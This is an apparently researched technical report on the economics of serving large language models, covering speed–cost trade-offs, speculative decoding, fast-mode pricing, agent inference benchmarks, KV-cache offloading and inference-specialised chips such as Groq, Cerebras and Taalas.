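The full model includes all four kinds of time. For each language model, the table gives a compromise between speed and cost, then the highest speed at any price. All figures are for H100s and assume speculative decoding, a method of generating several tokens per step, explained below.

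| Model | Tokens a second | Cost per million | Chips | Batch | Highest speed | Chips at highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 122 | 48 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 | 199 | 125 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 215 | 14 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit, reported design) | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 106 | 460 |

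To balance speed against cost, Erdil assumed that a token's value to a customer rises as a power of the speed at which it is generated. An exponent of about 3 matched the market in 2024, although Erdil labels these results with an exponent of 4.

The highest speed is never more than twice the compromise speed, and the last part of the increase is extremely expensive. For Llama 3 70B, each chip generates about 2,080 tokens a second at the compromise. At the highest speed, 24 chips serve a single copy, so each chip generates only 8 tokens a second and a million tokens cost about $70, compared with $0.27 at the compromise (own arithmetic). The Llama figure is not an outlier, since Pope said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving copies without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

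DeepSeek-V3 is unusual in reaching its highest speed on fewer chips than it uses at the compromise between speed and cost. A single copy uses only a small part of this mixture-of-experts model for each token, so there is little memory reading to divide among chips, and extra chips would mostly add delay.

Epoch AI derives some rules of thumb from the simplified model. The speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Google's researchers had measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Scaling up from the smallest version's time, the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two (own arithmetic). Extra layers slow a model more than extra width does, because each layer adds another round of exchanges between chips. Some designs,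 including PaLM's, run the two halves of a layer in parallel, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two.

### Why network delay matters more than network bandwidth

Epoch AI finds that latency, rather than bandwidth, accounts for most of the network time unless chips exchange more than about 10 MB at once. Exchanging that much requires a batch of roughly 500 per chip, which is too large for fast service. With a common communication method on an eight-chip H100 machine, an exchange takes 30 microseconds even if the chips send only one byte.

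The delays alone limit speed. With Erdil's lower figures of 4 and 6.8 microseconds, Llama 3 70B spends about 3.5 milliseconds per token just on starting its 320 calculations and exchanges. Even if memory and arithmetic took no time, a copy could write at most about 290 tokens a second without speculative decoding (own arithmetic). Network transfer affects the cost of approaching this limit. Early results from the chip maker Groq support the emphasis on delay. Its chips read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, but in 2024 they usually served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on Nvidia chips.

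Erdil's predictions match the commercial speeds of 2024 quite well, even though he did not tune the physical part of his model to them. But the predictions are for H100s in groups of eight. In a rack of 72 chips, many more chips can exchange data over fast links, which should raise the maximum speed, though it is uncertain by how much. In Erdil's comparison of three Nvidia generations, the highest speed for Llama 3 70B rose only from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 152 on the H100.

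### Writing several tokens in one step

Speculative decoding produces several tokens per copy in each step, instead of the one assumed so far. A small, fast model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in a single step. The guessed tokens already exist, so they can go through the large model together, as in prefill. The software keeps the guesses before the first one that fails, replaces that one, and continues from there.

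The software can accept a drafted token even when the drafter and the large model give it different probabilities. If the drafter gave the token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software accepts it with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement, favouring tokens to which the drafter gave too little probability. With these rules, the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

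Finn, in *The economics of speculative decoding*, gives a formula for the average number of tokens per step, where α is the chance that a guess passes and γ is the number of guesses:

tokens per step = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With four guesses and an 80% chance of acceptance for each, a step yields 3.4 tokens on average. If a step of the large model takes 10 milliseconds and the drafter needs half a millisecond per guess, a round takes 12 milliseconds, or 3.6 per token, and the copy runs 2.8 times as fast as without the drafter (own arithmetic with invented times). The 80% is plausible, since Epoch AI found acceptance rates of 70–90% between Llama models of different sizes. Real rates tend to fall for later guesses, so the formula somewhat overestimates the gain.

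In multi-token prediction, the drafter is a small addition to the large model and bases its guesses on the large model's internal results. The checking works the same way.

Speculative decoding gains speed by using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode. Once the chips have read a weight, they can apply it to five tokens almost as quickly as to one. The guessed tokens also belong to the same copy of the model, so they share one reading of its KV cache, whereas different copies in a batch each need their own cache read. Network delays occur once per step, however many tokens the step produces. In Epoch AI's calculations, speculative decoding raised the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens rose only from $6.54 to $7.33. Llama 3 70B went from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost.

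A large batch uses up the chips' spare computing capacity. If the chips are already compute-bound, checking five tokens takes about five times as long as writing one. The round in the example would then take 52 milliseconds, or more than 15 milliseconds per token, so the copy would generate tokens faster without guesses (own arithmetic).

Mixture-of-experts models have the opposite problem at small batches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 6 of its 256 selectable experts for each token, plus one that every token shares. For a single copy, each guess needs mostly different experts, so the chips must read nearly as many additional expert weights as for a new token. According to Finn, guesses add little time in this part of the model only when a step contains well over 43 tokens, because by then the chips are reading most of the experts anyway. They continue to add little time up to about 11,000 tokens.

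Latent attention also reduces the spare compute available for checking guesses. On a B200, this kind of attention is barely memory-bound with one token per copy and already compute-bound with two, so even the first guess adds nearly its full computing time there. DeepSeek-V4 shortens the stored text before most of its attention, which leaves some room for guesses at moderate lengths. Overall, Finn finds that making no guesses is best at some small batch sizes.

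That conclusion may be too pessimistic for fast service. Finn's calculation covers reading and arithmetic but leaves out fixed delays, and spreading those delays over several tokens helps most when a copy runs fast. The measurements in the next section also suggest this. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model with latent attention, and its fastest results from conventional software on long inputs used multi-token prediction.

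### Lowering the delay with software

Ordinary GPU software still leaves most of the available speed unused. To write one token for a single copy, GLM-5 has to read about 21 GB of weights at 4 bits. Eight B200s have enough memory bandwidth for about 3,000 tokens a second, even without speculative decoding, but the best conventional result in SemiAnalysis' benchmark was 256 tokens a second.

SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel takes time to start and stop, and it writes intermediate results to memory for the next one to read. In a large batch this overhead is spread over many tokens, but when a single copy runs alone, all of it falls on that copy. New chips don't solve the problem, because memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold per generation but the delay before the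 first byte arrives from memory has not improved at all.

TileRT is software that turns the whole decode stage into one program that stays on the chip. Because the program starts only once, it avoids many of the starting delays in Erdil's model. Some parts of the chip load data while others calculate or communicate, so network time can overlap with other work, which Erdil assumed was impossible. TileRT also gives whole chips different jobs. In the attention layers of GLM-5.1, one of the eight chips selects which earlier tokens matter and the other seven do the rest.

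The table shows tokens per second for one copy, with 1,000 tokens of output. TileRT ran on eight B200s, and the conventional results are the best from any Nvidia system in the comparison.

| Input tokens | TileRT, 8-bit | Conventional, 8-bit | Conventional, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 494 | 136 | 256 |
| 8,000 | 340 | 114 | 181 |

TileRT is about three times as fast at the same precision, so much of what looked like a hardware limit was due to software. It is still well below the limit set by memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, eight B200s could read the weights fast enough for about 1,500 tokens a second, three times the best result (own arithmetic).

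So far, this speed requires a batch of one, with eight chips serving a single copy. With 8,000 tokens of input, the TileRT set-up processed 160 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output. A GB300 rack with conventional software processed 240 per chip while serving 12 copies at 154 tokens a second each. TileRT therefore ran a copy more than twice as fast but processed a third fewer tokens per chip, a much better trade-off than the steep curve at the start of this section shows. The main drawback is that engineers have to rebuild much of the program for each new model design. TileRT publicly supports only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, though the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast services that run on it.

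An operator can switch ordinary GPUs between fast and slow service as demand changes, but has to decide in advance how many specialised chips to buy for fast service.

### What providers charge for speed

AI companies now sell "fast modes", in which customers pay more per token to get the same model at a higher serial speed. When Pope gave his lecture in April 2026, the podcast's host described the offer as 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price. This was accurate for Anthropic, which charged $150 per million output tokens for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, compared with $25 at standard speed.

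Fast mode has since become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at twice the standard price for every current model that offers it. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a fast price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Vaughan's *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (2026) gives a standard price of $20. The last two rows are from a May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Speed* and cover the company's coding agent, which charges in credits.

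| Model | Standard, per million output tokens | Fast | Price ratio | Advertised speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 (fast mode withdrawn) | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 times |
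| GPT-5.5 in Codex | credits | credits | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | credits | credits | 2 | 1.5 times |

These price ratios confirm that speed costs extra, but they are a poor measure of how much. Anthropic's ratio fell from 6 to 2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while the advertised speed stayed the same. The underlying cost ratio may have fallen too, but probably not threefold in one version. On the curve SemiAnalysis measured, making copies 2.5 times as fast reduces throughput almost fourfold on average (own arithmetic). Anthropic's old price ratio was well above that and its new one is well below it, although the true cost ratio depends on where on the curve a provider starts.

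Input pricing also shows that price differs from cost. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the gain is mainly in output speed, with little change in the wait for the first token. The chips presumably do much the same work in prefill as at standard speed, but Anthropic doubles the price of input tokens as well as output tokens. A session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.50 at standard speed and $1.00 in fast mode, if nothing comes from the cache. Input accounts for $0.20 of the extra $0.50 (own arithmetic).

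Customers may also be paying for reliability, since OpenAI guarantees that GPT-5.6 Sol will exceed 80 tokens a second 99% of the time in fast mode. Neither company reveals how much of the speed comes from smaller batches, more chips, better guesses or different hardware. OpenAI does say that its even faster service, advertised at up to 14 times the standard speed in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), runs on specialised chips from Cerebras.

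Fast modes also cast doubt on Erdil's estimate of what speed is worth. With an exponent of 3, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast would be worth almost 16 times as much (own arithmetic), so everyone should choose fast mode at twice the price. But Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and when cost matters more than speed.

### Why a very slow mode saves little

Once the batch is full, adding copies barely reduces the cost per token, because each copy needs its own arithmetic and KV cache. Pope said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a hypothetical "slow mode" would therefore not be much cheaper than ordinary service. In the Llama 3 70B example, doubling the batch on two H100s would halve the speed of each copy and leave the cost at about $0.08 per million tokens (this report's calculation).

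Anthropic offers a 50% discount on requests that can wait, probably because it can run them when its chips would otherwise be idle. A company that keeps its chips busy day and night with its own agents has no idle time to fill, so it would save very little by running those agents more slowly than a full batch requires.

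## How many agents a chip can serve

Many of the speed and cost figures above come from tests that send each request once, often with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An agent instead sends its growing text to the model dozens to hundreds of times in a row, according to NVIDIA.

Two benchmarks launched in 2026 replay recorded coding sessions to test chips under this load. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced AgentPerf, which uses sessions of agents fixing problems in public code. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a similar test within SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. The test's first sessions were 393 recordings of SemiAnalysis' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table compares the two benchmarks. AgentPerf's output lengths come from *AA-AgentPerf* and its pauses from *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, both by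 Artificial Analysis.

| | AgentPerf | AgentX, with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Input per request | 27,000 tokens on average, at most 131,000 | 88,000 tokens at the median, over 272,000 in one request out of ten |
| Output per request | 150 tokens at the median, over 2,000 in one out of twenty | 413 tokens at the median, over 3,700 in one out of twenty |
| Pauses for tools | about 1 second at the median, at most 5 seconds | as recorded |

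In both benchmarks, a typical request has roughly two hundred times as much input as output (own arithmetic). Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the input can come from the KV cache. At 95%, a request with 88,000 tokens needs prefill for only 4,400 of them, so losing the cache multiplies the prefill work by twenty (own arithmetic). In one test with the model MiniMax M3, sessions kept returning to chips that didn't hold their caches, so only 29% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have.

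Subagents start with fresh text, so they add bursts of prefill that can hold up every other agent on the same chips. In the serving program SGLang, some chips always did their queued prefill first, while agents on neighbouring chips waited for their next token. When developers forced rounds of decode in between, output throughput rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. An agent that waits 59 seconds and then writes 413 tokens at 50 tokens a second averages about 6 tokens a second overall (own arithmetic).

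### Moving caches to slower memory

While an agent waits for its tests, operators can free HBM by offloading its cache, which means moving it to slower, cheaper memory. The cache usually goes to DRAM, the ordinary memory of the server that houses the AI chips, or to solid-state drives, which are slower still. When the agent needs the chips again, the software copies the cache back into HBM.

The software typically writes everything to DRAM and HBM at the same time, so a small DRAM store holds little that HBM doesn't already have. Quilici and colleagues therefore say that offloading works best when the DRAM store is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the HBM space for caches. They measured how often chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, found earlier text in each kind of memory. Each system had eight chips and 3 TB of DRAM.

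| Chips | Sessions at once | Cache held in HBM | Input found in HBM | Input found in DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | 196 | 22 million tokens | 73% | nearly 20% |
| Eight B300s | 384 | 43 million tokens | 91% | 1.4% |

A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200, but the B300s held about twice as much cache because the weights take up the same space on both systems. The weights need 800 GB at four bits each, which leaves 640 GB on eight B200s and about 1,360 GB on eight B300s. Each B300 ran 48 sessions and each B200 about 25, so each session had roughly 112,000 tokens of cache in HBM on either system (own arithmetic). With DRAM, the B200s avoided about as much repeated prefill as the B300s, though for half as many sessions.

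Offloading can help a lot when HBM is too small. Developers running DeepSeek V4 in the serving program vLLM measured 82% more output with offloading than when the chips recomputed whatever no longer fitted. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a larger gain from a test by WEKA, which sells storage systems, and Nebius, which rents out AI chips. They ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours per set-up. Without offloading, 60% of prefill repeated earlier work. With a shared store on solid-state drives, the chips generated 3.7 times as many tokens, and the share of requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Both companies have an interest in the result. The test also compared the drives only with no offloading, so it doesn't show how much they add to ordinary DRAM.

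Offloading caches from HBM lets chips keep more sessions open, but it does little to increase the number they can generate text for at once, because the chips generally need a cache back in HBM before they can decode with it.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that rates chips by how many agents they can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. A Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"), describes the calculation and a growth estimate Epoch AI derived from it.

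The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The calculation covers arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links between chips and support for low-precision numbers, but not how well developed each chip's software is. The assumed context is almost as long as the longest tenth of AgentX's requests and about ten times as long as AgentPerf's average. On Kimi K2.6, a cache of that length would take about 9 GB, so a GB300 could hold only 30 even if it held no weights (own arithmetic).

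By this measure, one GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip. The next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. In the specifications above, bandwidth rises by a similar factor, 2.4, from the GB300 to Rubin, while memory capacity hardly changes. Bandwidth therefore seems to matter more than memory capacity for this step, at least in Epoch AI's model.

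Nexithon Technologies cites two comparisons from Epoch AI's report. A GB300 has the capacity of about 25 H100s, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Converting GB300s into H100s by their 8-bit speed would therefore understate the number of agents by a factor of ten. A GB300 in its 72-chip rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, which Nexithon attributes to the larger group of linked chips.

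Together, the ratios of 25 and 8 make an H200 worth about three H100s (own arithmetic), although it has the same processor and differs only in having more and faster memory. The explanation is probably the same as for the B200 and B300. Once the weights are loaded, all the extra memory is available for caches.

Epoch AI checked the index against measurements with Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. A GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The shortfall probably differs between chips, which would also distort the index's comparisons between them. Quilici and colleagues write that chips of the H100 and H200 generation run Kimi K3 poorly partly because developers have not focused on tuning the software for them.

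### Why capacity for agents outgrew computing power

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* combines the index with chip sales to estimate growth in worldwide capacity to run agents. This capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all AI chips sold up to each date. The 90% range for the 4.6-fold growth is 4.2 to 5.1. It reflects uncertainty about how many chips manufacturers shipped and in what systems, but not possible errors in the index itself.

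The gap comes mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, B300 and GB300. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of the 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the other chips, on average, for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic (own calculation). As Blackwell's share of all chips grew, the number of agents that a given amount of arithmetic could serve rose to about 1.8 times its mid-2025 level by mid-2026 (own calculation).

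Part of this advantage is invisible in 8-bit figures, since a GB300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If sales kept growing at that rate, growth in total capacity would fall from 4.6-fold towards 3.3-fold a year. The change to Blackwell was also an unusually large step, as the factors of 8 and 2.2 show.

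### AgentPerf's count of agents

AgentPerf raises the number of simulated agents until the system misses a target for speed or waiting time, then searches for the highest number that still passes. At launch, Artificial Analysis set three tiers for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

- 20 tokens a second, with the first token within 10 seconds
- 60 tokens a second, with the first token within 5 seconds
- 180 tokens a second, with the first token within 3 seconds

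Three-quarters of all requests have to reach the speed, and 95% have to meet the limit on waiting time. NVIDIA gives these results for the lowest tier:

| | GB300, 72-chip rack | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |

NVIDIA's technical post puts the lowest tier at 30 tokens a second rather than 20, so the exact speed behind these numbers is uncertain. NVIDIA's other post on the benchmark uses Artificial Analysis' tiers of 20 and 60, and says that the GB300 serves far more agents per megawatt than the H200 at both speeds.

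The GB300's lead over the H200 is 41-fold per chip, about five times what Epoch AI's index suggests (own arithmetic). Differences in set-up may explain part of this discrepancy. NVIDIA submitted a tuned set-up for the GB300, which Artificial Analysis ran and verified. Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up itself and warns that it may have more room for improvement. The choice of model also matters. According to Quilici and colleagues, the H200 can serve DeepSeek V4 to a few agents at reasonable cost but doesn't have enough memory for many. With a smaller model, the gap between the chips would probably be much narrower.

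The figures per megawatt are too high for planning a data centre, because Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the processor and its HBM draw. The two GB300 results imply about 0.94 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* lists tokens per chip and per megawatt that imply about 2.1 kilowatts for the same chip, presumably because it includes the rest of the server and the cooling. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, a megawatt would run about 27,000 agents, not 61,400 (own arithmetic).

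AgentPerf has since dropped the fixed tiers. It now publishes a curve of total throughput against speed per agent for each system.

### AgentX's throughput at a given speed

The main load setting in AgentX is the number of live sessions. SemiAnalysis counts a session and all its subagents as one, so a session may have several requests running at once, or none during a pause. The results show how many tokens each chip handles at a given speed per agent.

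SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 4,015 tokens a second for each B200 and 19,064 for each GB300 when every agent gets 72 tokens a second. These figures include input tokens, apparently even those read from the cache, as AgentPerf's do, so dividing 19,064 by 72 doesn't give the number of agents a GB300 can serve. If the median request from the DeepSeek runs is typical, only about one token in 200 is output. Each GB300 then generates roughly 90 output tokens a second, enough for one or two agents at a time (own arithmetic). More sessions than that can be live, since many are in prefill or waiting for tools.

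These results also become outdated quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports only 8,047 tokens a second for a GB300 on the same benchmark and model, even though each agent runs at a slower 50 tokens a second. Serving each agent more slowly should raise total throughput, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the serving software.

NVIDIA has published its own AgentX results, in which the Vera Rubin rack handles up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack. Epoch AI's factor is only 2.2 per chip. NVIDIA's figure is probably so much higher because it is for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per agent, which is close enough to the GB300's speed limit that the GB300 loses most of its throughput. NVIDIA also reports that a GB300 handles up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as many on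 Kimi K3, a much larger model that evidently runs poorly on the H200.

None of these tests grades the agents' work. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* says that such a benchmark doesn't check whether an agent fixed a bug. AgentX makes the model write exactly as many tokens as in the recording, so a model that could finish the job with half the tokens scores no better. AgentPerf simulates tool calls with delays instead of running them. Both benchmarks use open-weight models and coding sessions, so their results are weak evidence about the closed models that AI companies would use for research, or about agents that wait hours for an experiment.

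### What higher speed costs in agents

Each of AgentPerf's launch tiers is three times as fast as the one below it. Tool calls take just as long at any speed, so an agent that writes three times as fast produces less than three times as many tokens an hour. If the chips' total output stays the same, they can therefore serve more than a third as many agents at the higher speed. The table works this out for the median turn of 150 tokens and a one-second tool call, starting from NVIDIA's 57.5 agents per GB300 at 20 tokens a second. It ignores the wait for the first token (own arithmetic).

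| Speed | Writing time per turn | Turns per minute | Share of time spent waiting for tools | Agents per GB300, if total output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 7.5 s | 7 | 12% | 57.5 |
| 60 tokens a second | 2.5 s | 17 | 29% | 24 |
| 180 tokens a second | 0.8 s | 33 | 55% | 12 |

The last column is too optimistic, because total output falls as speed rises. On the SemiAnalysis curve in the previous section, tripling the speed reduced throughput about fivefold on average. That would leave about 5 agents per GB300 at 60 tokens a second instead of 24. The curve comes from a different test and is less steep at low speeds, so the true number is probably between the two. Pauses also waste more memory at higher speeds. At 180 tokens a second, a typical agent spends more than half its time waiting for tools while its cache stays in memory, and a one-second pause leaves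 little time to move the cache out.

Results from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, show that serving each request much faster can greatly reduce total throughput. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once wrote about 32 tokens a second for each and 48,929 in total. With only five requests, a system of the same class wrote 161 tokens a second for each but 804 in total. It was five times as fast per request, but served about 1/300 as many requests and had 98% less throughput (own arithmetic). With 1,536 requests, however, one in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token, compared with 0.2 seconds with five requests.

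The added cost of running faster also differs between chips. SemiAnalysis compared the GB300 with AMD's MI355X on Kimi K2 models, using fixed requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. At the slowest of three speeds, the GB300 handled four times as many tokens as the MI355X, and a million tokens cost $0.049 on the GB300 and $0.130 on the MI355X. At the fastest speed, the GB300 handled only 10% more tokens, and a million cost $0.354, compared with $0.253 on the MI355X. For these models, the GB300 is therefore cheaper per token for running many slow agents, and the MI355X is cheaper for running fast ones.

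## Chips built for inference and what they change

The GB300 and the MI355X are GPUs that companies use for both training and inference, and they keep weights and KV caches in HBM. Several companies now make chips mainly for inference, and some of these chips use no HBM. Most of the designs place the weights closer to the arithmetic units, so a copy of the model spends less time waiting for them. Each design has a drawback, usually less memory capacity or less freedom to switch to another model.

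### Keeping the model in SRAM

SRAM is memory built into the processor. GPUs use their SRAM to hold data temporarily as it arrives from HBM. Groq and Cerebras make chips that keep the weights and caches in SRAM for as long as the model runs.

According to the specifications that Golden and colleagues list, Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), reads 80 TB a second from memory but holds only 0.23 GB. It can read its whole memory in about 3 microseconds, while a B200 needs 22.5 milliseconds (own arithmetic). Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets the timing of each operation in advance, so the chip needs little control circuitry.

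Each chip has so little memory that the operator has to spread a model over many of them. Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights needs about 610 chips, and a model with a trillion 4-bit weights needs about 2,200, not counting the KV cache (own arithmetic). Golden and colleagues calculated how various chips would run Llama 3.1 70B with a text of 128,000 tokens. Groq's chips offered one of the best combinations of decode speed and energy use when the calculation assumed that communication took no time, but not when it included realistic delays.

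Cerebras avoids many of these exchanges by making a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which chipmakers normally cut into many separate processors. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that Cerebras runs wiring across the lines where the cuts would go. Its current version, the WSE-3, holds 44 GB and reads 21,000 TB a second, about half the memory of an H100 and 6,000 times the bandwidth. Golden and colleagues estimate that sending a byte 161 millimetres across the wafer takes about 34,000 times less energy than sending it between H100s. Their printed formula divides power by time where it should multiply, so the exact factor is doubtful.

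Large models don't fit on one wafer. Adiletta and colleagues count four wafers for a model with 70 billion weights, and Dean estimates about ten for Llama 3.1 405B. Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism to divide the layers among the wafers. On GPUs this doesn't increase speed, but a wafer reads its entire memory in about 2 microseconds (own arithmetic), so the reading time hardly matters. According to damnang2's *The inference chip architecture map*, Cerebras can also stream weights to the wafer from a separate store called MemoryX. For decode, that would lose the benefit of the wafer's fast memory, because every token would have to wait for weights to arrive over the link from the store.

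### Wiring one model into the chip

Taalas, another start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, which Turing Post describes as etching the model into silicon. *The next phase of artificial intelligence may require very different processors* reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have proposed a similar chip, in which the layout of the metal wires encodes the weights.

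Such a chip never fetches weights from memory. Large batches therefore lose their main advantage, which is sharing each read of the weights among many texts. A single copy can run at full speed without making each token more expensive, provided requests keep the chip busy. The KV caches still have to be stored in ordinary memory because they differ from one text to the next.

The drawback is that a new model requires a new chip, and larger models need more silicon. The design is particularly wasteful for mixture-of-experts models, because the chip would need circuits for every expert but would use only a few per cent of them for any one token. The commentator mtrajan claims in *Inference Blindness* that a team of 24 people in Toronto, apparently Taalas, has shipped a chip with 100 times faster inference. The speedup would mean little for research agents if it applied only to a small model.

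A chip takes 12 to 18 months to design, according to the article on the Chinese proposal. Open models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, going by a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a chipmaker started with the best open model, the finished chip would run a model 16 to 22 months behind the frontier (own arithmetic). Changing only the wiring and reusing the rest of the design could be faster. Wired-in chips are still worth making only if very many users want the same model for a long time, and an AI company's own researchers usually want the newest one. Such chips could make sense for a small model that rarely changes, such as one that summarises files for the main agent.

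### Chips designed by cloud companies

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium still use HBM. Peake notes that both are systolic arrays, which are grids of arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. This keeps intermediate results near the units that use them, but the weights and caches have to travel as far as on a GPU. A TPU v5e takes about 20 milliseconds to read its full memory, and an H100 takes 24 (own arithmetic). These chips are somewhat less general than GPUs, and their trade-off between speed and number of copies is much the same.

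Google's and Amazon's chips mainly change the price. By Epoch AI's estimate, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. But the Google and Amazon figures are based on what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia figures are based on prices that include Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs only about $6,400 to produce. At that price, it would give about nine times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 at its selling price, more than either cloud chip (own arithmetic). Most of the saving therefore probably comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin. This saving lowers the cost per token at every speed for the companies that design the chips, and it doesn't require more users per model instance than any HBM chip needs.

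### Giving parts of the work to different chips

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, so a chip that does both is rarely well matched to either. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in September 2025, uses separate GPUs for the two stages. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this makes better use of both arithmetic and bandwidth without changing any chip's rated figures. A count of H100-equivalents would therefore not reflect the improvement. Separating the stages also keeps one agent's prefill from delaying another agent's decode.

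The prefill chips have to send the KV cache to the decode chips, but this is fairly quick. On Kimi K2.6, the cache for AgentX's median request of 88,000 tokens is about 3.1 GB, which would take about 31 milliseconds to send over the links between GB300 racks (own arithmetic). A bigger problem is that the operator must decide in advance how many chips of each kind to buy. When agents lose their caches as often as in the MiniMax M3 test described above, prefill work rises about 18-fold (own arithmetic), and decode chips can't easily take on the extra work if their hardware is different. Splitting the stages should help most at moderate speeds, where many agents share the same chips and prefill would otherwise interrupt decode often.

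Operators can also split decode itself between two kinds of chip. Attention needs room for every agent's cache, while the remaining layers need only the weights, which all agents share. Chips with HBM could do the attention while SRAM chips did everything else. The operator would then buy enough SRAM to hold the model once, and each additional agent would take up only HBM.

Data would have to go back and forth between the two kinds of chip in every layer. A model with 80 layers would need 160 transfers per token, so a delay of ten microseconds per transfer would limit each copy to 625 tokens a second. The caches would also still have to be read from HBM. At 1,000 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, reading the cache of an agent with 128,000 tokens of text would use more than half of a B200's rated bandwidth, so each B200 could serve only one such agent (own arithmetic). The split makes high speeds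 possible with longer texts, but running agents this way remains expensive.

### Bandwidth and capacity per dollar

The prices in Dean's forecast allow a comparison between SRAM and HBM. For the WSE-3, the table uses $2.5 million, the middle of his $2–3 million range. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Chip | Bandwidth | Capacity | Cost | Bandwidth per $1,000 | Capacity per $1,000 |
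|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.6 TB/s | 90 GB | $40,000 | 90 GB/s | 2,250 MB |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 192 GB | $50,000 | 160 GB/s | 3,840 MB |
| WSE-3 | 21,000 TB/s | 44 GB | $2.5 million | 8,400 GB/s | 18 MB |

Per dollar, the wafer provides 93 times as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but 1/128 of the memory capacity. The same comparison with a B200 gives about 53 times the bandwidth and less than 1/200 of the capacity.

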